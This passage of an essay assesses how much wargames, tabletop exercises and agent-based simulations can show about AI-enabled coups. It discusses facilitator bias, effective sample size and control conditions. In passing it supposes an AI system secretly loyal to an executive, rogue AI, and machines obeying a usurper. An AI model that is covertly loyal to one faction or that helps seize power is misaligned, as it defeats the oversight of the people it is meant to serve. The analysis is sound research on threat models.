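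Epstein responds to this problem by separating explanation from prediction. Plate tectonics explains earthquakes, he says, but nobody can use it to predict the time and place of one. *Contra Epstein, Good Explanations Predict* (2009) replies that scientists have for centuries judged explanations centrally by their ability to predict, and that modellers needn't be so afraid of the charge that they can't forecast events. The disagreement looks smaller if predictions can be of general patterns as well as particular events. Plate tectonics implies that earthquakes will cluster along the edges of plates, and they do. A threshold model of an army could meet the same standard without predicting the day of a mutiny. It should imply, for example, that refusals come in bursts after long quiet periods and start among units that can see each other. If a modeller can't name any pattern that would count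 against the model, it hardly qualifies as an explanation.

Tabletop exercises are worse at establishing mechanisms, mainly because of how outcomes are decided. Rubel distinguishes games in which fixed rules and tables determine every outcome from games in which umpires do. With fixed rules, an analyst can trace a result back to the decisions that caused it. Umpires often start with the situation the sponsor needs the game to reach and invent events that would plausibly lead there. Rubel thinks such games are still useful for discovering relationships and flaws in plans, but not for seeing "who would win".

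One of Rubel's cases closely resembles the exercises on AI. In a large Naval War College game in 2000, the umpires had a small group of experts play the national leadership. Under pressure from the game's directors, this group made quick, aggressive decisions that let the naval players strike first and win a decisive victory. The official judgement was that fast, networked command was a very good thing. Rubel, who was there, thinks the unrealistic leadership invalidated any such judgement. A facilitator who improvises a court's response to a self-coup while a dozen players wait could likewise invalidate a finding about whether coups succeed.

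### What people tend to choose

An agent-based model is not evidence of what people would choose, because the modeller specifies the choices. In a tabletop exercise people do make the choices, but how much that is worth as evidence has been disputed for more than sixty years.

*Crisis Games and RAND* (2007) recounts how Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones argued about crisis games in 1964, in drafts they circulated through RAND's internal mail. Levine thought so little had changed by 1991 that he published the whole exchange as RAND's *Crisis Games 27 Years Later*. Levine, the sceptic, argued that games put "ersatz people" into an "ersatz history", since the players aren't the leaders they represent and the scenario departs from the present. He also feared that players would mistake a plausible scenario for a probable one because they had lived through it, and that officials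 would treat a game's outcome as a confirmed conclusion about policy.

Schelling defended games by arguing that some things cannot come from one person, or from one team working together. Real misunderstandings, bluffs and failed attempts to signal an intention arise only when a game has at least two groups that don't know each other's plans. He compared a designer to an artist who has hidden a face in a picture. The artist already knows where the face is, so the only way to learn how hard it is to find is to show the picture to someone else.

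The best argument for exercises about AI-enabled coups is that they can show whether people would notice one, and much depends on that. Davidson and colleagues can describe an AI system that is secretly loyal to an executive, but because they thought of it themselves, they are badly placed to judge how obvious it would be to a defence minister. The published account of RAND's rogue AI exercise mentions no player suggesting an American plotter. If ten more groups had the same clues and none of them suggested one, that would be worrying evidence about officials, even if the rest of the scenario were unrealistic.

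Jones answered the complaint about invented history by saying that one could write a usable scenario for three or four years ahead from today's newspapers, adding only tomorrow's equipment. He knew of no better method, and thought re-fighting the last war was worse. That seems right for most Cold War crises, but for an AI-enabled coup there is no agreement on what tomorrow's equipment will be able to do. A scenario may describe the politics accurately while the facilitator still has to guess whether the robots would obey.

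Only some parts of an exercise are simulated. Rubel notes that when a game tests how a headquarters passes on information, the players really are passing on information, even though the battle is imaginary. Similarly, an exercise about a self-coup involves real persuasion and real confusion, and a player who forgets to telephone the chief justice has made a real mistake. The fear, the loyalty and the robots are imaginary.

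Rubel says players are more aggressive than they would be with lives at stake, partly because the game ends and they don't need to save anything for afterwards. Designers of coup exercises usually worry that this makes the usurper too bold, and it should also make the resisters too brave. A retired general who refuses an unlawful order in a conference room loses nothing, whereas a serving officer might lose a career or be shot. It isn't clear which effect is larger, so one can't correct for them by assuming that real coups would be slightly less likely than simulated ones.

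The political scientists Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022) make a more confident case for wargames in *Wargaming for International Relations research*. They argue that wargames let researchers study rare events and decisions that are otherwise difficult to observe. They see the main advantage as ecological validity, meaning how closely behaviour in the test resembles behaviour in the world. According to Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, they give four grounds for this. Games immerse people more than a questionnaire does, and senior players resemble real decision-makers more than ordinary survey respondents do. Players also deal with each other, as officials would, and face the consequences of their decisions.

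RAND's "Day After" exercises on AI do well on the first three grounds but fail the last, because the second crisis happens whatever the players recommended in the first. Rubel would judge them more harshly, since he doesn't count an event as a wargame if its only data are what the participants said. He reports that insiders call such an event a BOGSAT, for "Bunch of Guys Sitting around a Table". His standard seems too strict if the question is whether a committee would spot something, because then the discussion is what one wants to observe.

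Tecott, who taught at the Naval War College, likes the article but doubts that the four grounds are enough. She thinks it is easy to be more realistic than a survey, and still a leap to assume that players would behave like policymakers facing the deaths of millions. She also worries that insights from one scenario may not apply to the next, and that adjudicators steer games where they want without admitting it. She advises scholars not to use wargames for questions on which they have plenty of real data. That rule clearly allows wargames about AI-enabled coups, since none has happened.

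### Games as experiments

Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues (2018), in *Next-generation wargames*, proposed addressing many of these problems with the methods of experimental social science. Online games with many players would produce large datasets that other researchers could replicate. In War on the Rocks, Lin-Greenberg described a similar approach for smaller groups, in which researchers run nearly identical wargames side by side to find out whether leaders respond differently to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft. The control games leave out the factor being studied, so any consistent difference between the two sets must come from that factor or from chance.

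The locked legislature would suit this design. In half the groups, the head of government orders police officers to keep the members out, and in the other half she orders the AI security system to do it. Everything else stays the same, and the researchers count how often the general intervenes.

If generals intervened 60 percent of the time against police officers and 30 percent against machines, researchers would need about 40 groups for each version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. With ten players in a group, that is 800 people. If the true rates were 60 and 50 percent, they would need about 385 groups for each version, or 7,700 people. Researchers are not going to find that many generals and judges, so those who want experiments keep turning to online games, students and language models. Each substitute weakens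 one of the four reasons wargames were attractive, and researchers have already found failures in how language models imitate people.

### Forty-three games that count as nine

Few groups have run an AI exercise anything like as often as Intelligence Rising, with 43 games in the published study. But games under the same facilitator resemble each other, because the same person decides what a treaty achieves or how hard a nationalisation is. Statisticians have a standard correction for this:

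effective number of runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of runs and m is the average number per facilitator. The correlation ρ measures how much more alike two runs are when they share a facilitator, from 0 (no more alike) to 1 (identical). With 43 runs and three facilitators, m is about 14.3. If ρ is 0.3, the denominator is 1 + 13.3 × 0.3, or about 5, so the 43 games carry about as much information as nine independent ones.

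Nobody has measured ρ for this game, so 0.3 is only a guess. The formula would give 18 games at 0.1 and fewer than six at 0.5. It also assumes three equal and separate groups, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the facilitators ran 20, 19 and 15 games. The total of 54 counts some games more than once because the facilitators sometimes worked together, which would also make them more alike.

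The difference affects the precision of any percentage drawn from the games. Suppose that a government and a company form a bloc in 26 of the 43 games, or about 60 percent. If the games were independent, the margin of error would be about 15 points either way. If they are equivalent to only nine independent games, it is about 33 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from about a quarter to nine tenths. Running more games with the same three facilitators and the same ρ wouldn't help much, since even a thousand would be equivalent to slightly fewer than ten independent games. Spreading the original 43 among ten facilitators would make them equivalent to about 22.

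The correction accounts only for differences between the facilitators, not for any influence all three share as the game's designers and the study's co-authors. The players weren't a random sample either, since most came through word of mouth. All five conference games took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, whose members tend to be very interested in AI risk. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge all of this but also see an advantage in it, since at least 39 of the games included players who worked in AI development or governance or were training to. The players therefore knew the subject, but many had probably learned it from the same people.

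Agent-based models show this problem most clearly, because every run comes from one author's assumptions. Running the model more times makes the result more precise but doesn't correct any errors in those assumptions. League and Dawson make a similar point about games between language models, comparing repeated runs to a butcher weighing a steak a hundred times with a thumb on the scale.

### When the rules would have produced it anyway

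When a game's rules push players toward an outcome, seeing that outcome should change a reader's mind less. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that real governments and companies would deploy a dangerous AI system sooner than let a rival get there first. Suppose also that players in a game will race with probability 0.8 if this claim is true, and with probability 0.6 if it is false, because the rules tell them to win. Seeing the players race should then raise the reader's estimate only to about 13 percent.

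If 1,000 such readers each lived in a separate world, the tendency would be real in 100 worlds, and the game would produce a race in 80 of them. It would also produce a race in 540 of the other 900. Of the 620 readers who saw a race, only 80, or 13 percent, would be in a world where the tendency is real, up from 10 percent before the game. If the rules alone produced a race only 20 percent of the time, the same result would raise the figure to 31 percent.

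More runs help only if they are independent and we know how often the rules produce a race by themselves. Seven races in nine games would raise the reader's confidence from 10 percent to 17. About the same proportion in 43 fully independent games, 34 races, would raise it to 79 percent, so it matters a great deal whether those games count as 43 or as nine. The 79 percent also assumes that the rules alone would produce a race 60 percent of the time. If the true figure were 75 percent, the same 34 races would raise the reader's confidence only to 12 percent.

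All these inputs are invented, and a reader who started from different assumptions would reach a different conclusion. But anyone who uses a game to learn what real leaders tend to do is relying on some estimate of how often the rules alone would have produced the same result, and hardly any published exercise gives one. League and Dawson's small experiment, in which the outbreak of war depended on the stated objective, suggests that this rate can be high.

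### Probabilities

Neither wargames nor agent-based simulations can supply the probability of an AI-enabled coup. Rubel advises against attaching any significance to how often something happens in games. He describes a military organisation that combined the findings of many games and gave more weight to those that kept recurring, but the same senior experts were invited repeatedly and made the same remarks each time. In another example, a type of ship is sunk in two different games, which looks like a weakness in the ship, but in one of them the umpires had sunk it on purpose to see how the players would report the loss.

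Several organisations have found that players race to build advanced AI. How far these findings confirm one another depends partly on how many people played in more than one of the games and how many designers had read each other's scenarios.

Using dice to decide outcomes doesn't make a single wargame reliable evidence. In a board game that Rubel's students designed, a small fleet crushed a much larger one after five lucky rolls in a row, each with a one in five chance of a hit. A frustrated player complained, "This is a dice game, not a capabilities game!" The odds of five such rolls are about three in 10,000, and Rubel doubts that real commanders are that brilliant or that incompetent so often. A thousand repetitions would show how rare the result was, but most wargames take place only once, so people remember whatever outcome the dice happened to produce.

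A computer can run an agent-based model a thousand times and count how often a seizure of power succeeds. The resulting percentage describes how the program behaves, though it can look like the probability of a real event. It becomes a forecast about a country only after researchers have checked many such percentages against real events, as forecasters of irregular leadership changes did. No such check is possible yet because there have been no AI-enabled coups.

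Lin-Greenberg and colleagues advise designers to aim for realism, not prediction, but Tecott thinks this undersells their own method. If a repeated experiment shows that a factor changes what players do, researchers have learned something about its probable effect, even if they can't say how often the whole event will occur. For example, an exercise might show that generals intervene half as often against machines as against policemen. A government could act on that without knowing whether the yearly risk of a coup is one in 50 or one in 5,000.

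### Vivid stories

Levine feared that officials would treat games as evidence. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) raises a similar concern about AI companies' crisis rehearsals and points to earlier examples. In 1983, a hundred million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, and President Reagan wrote in his diary that it had affected him. RAND used the phrase "the day after" for its own exercises in the 1990s, including one published in 1996 in which Iran cripples its neighbours and the United States with cyberattacks. The United States is now at war with Iran, and Lawson observes that cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses.

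Lawson argues that such scenarios work as marketing. In his account, a company tells a frightening story to an audience that matters to it, here members of Congress, and journalists then report the scenario as evidence of the threat because they assume such serious people wouldn't rehearse for nothing. He objects to how the story is used after the exercise, not to all planning, and he allows that political scientists have been making wargames more systematic.

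Exercises about seizures of power have had this problem too, as when John Eastman's correspondent treated two of the Transition Integrity Project's games as threats to prepare for. But Lawson's argument doesn't show that the warnings are wrong, because a company can profit from a correct warning, and one cyberwar that fell short of expectations doesn't show that AI-driven attacks will too. He argues that the story itself should barely change one's estimate of the danger, and the arithmetic on a 10 percent belief suggests the same.

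Smith and colleagues don't claim to forecast anything with their exercises. They think the effects of very advanced AI are so uncertain that the United States will probably make most of its policy in response to crises, but that it can still prepare by working out beforehand what it would need to know and do.

Fire drills are worth holding without a forecast of how likely a fire is, because they take an hour and do no harm. The same is true of many precautions against AI-enabled coups, such as requiring several people to approve a large operation by military robots, which would be sensible across a wide range of probabilities. But some preparations make another danger worse. A national off switch would help against a rogue AI, but it would also help a usurper who controlled it. If the benefit in one case is as large as the damage in the other, the switch is worth having only if the rogue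 AI is more likely. That choice requires at least a comparative forecast, and a committee that has just spent two hours imagining a rogue AI isn't in a good position to make one.

### What would add weight

The most valuable change would be to have independent teams run the simulations. Ten facilitators who trained together are better than three, but separate designers with different expectations would be better still. Comparing the two rival simulations of the 2020 election revealed more about the organisers' influence than either could have alone, though nobody planned them as an experiment. In a planned experiment, believers and sceptics would agree on one scenario and then run it separately.

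Results should also be independent of whoever pays for them. Rubel uses the term "whispers" for results that a sponsor would prefer not to hear. Before the battle of Midway in 1942, Japanese officers wargaming their own plan asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed them, and the planners ignored the question because the answer would have ruined the plan. Rubel recommends disinterested sponsors and is doubtful about contractors, because they want the next contract. RAND paid for its rogue AI exercises with its own income and gifts from donors including Open Philanthropy and the investor Jaan Tallinn, both of whom have long funded work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings, which may well be true, but an outsider would find the same results more convincing from an organisation whose donors hoped for the opposite.

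Control conditions come next, because they measure the number that the calculation about racing had to guess. For Intelligence Rising, the control could be the same game with one rule changed so that every team wins if anyone develops safe AI. If players race almost as often under that rule, the instruction to win causes little of the racing, and the finding becomes much more interesting.

Organisers should also write down, before anyone plays, what they expect to happen and what result would change their minds. This takes little effort but is surprisingly rare. Without it, almost any outcome can look like a lesson afterwards. It would be particularly useful to RAND, which plans to look for trends once it has enough runs of the same scenario, and to use those trends to judge which policies are best. If its researchers decide in advance what counts as a trend and how many runs are enough,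 they can't stop at whichever point the pattern looks strongest.

A transcript would also let outsiders check whether an idea came from a player or the facilitator, which they cannot do for most of the exercises on AI. Slides for ISODARCO (2024), a school on disarmament, list habits that hinder such checks, including incidental note-taking, keeping data within organisations and treating designs as intellectual property. The Hoover Institution is building an open archive of wargames, according to PolicyEd, its education site. Full publication is awkward for exercises about coups, because a good transcript of people planning one is also a set of instructions, and retired generals may talk less freely if they expect their words to appear online. Removing names and giving the most sensitive parts only to vetted researchers would lose some of the benefit, but far less than publishing nothing.

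Modellers can state the range of every parameter and, as Epstein advises, sweep through those ranges to find the points at which the outcome flips. For the simple army that point is 1 − 1/d, so if d could be anywhere from 1.25 to 4, a usurper would need to automate somewhere between 20 and 75 percent of the force. That range is wide, but a defence ministry would know that it needed a better estimate of d.

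Exercises might help to estimate how many units must refuse an order before others refuse too. Tecott regrets that wargamers and modellers in government tend to regard each other with suspicion or contempt, and suggests that modellers could take their decision rules from games. Researchers could tell groups of junior officers that 5, 20 or 50 out of 100 units have refused an order, and record at what point each group also refuses. Because the officers would be in no danger, they would probably refuse more readily than they would in a real crisis, but their answers would still be better than invented thresholds.
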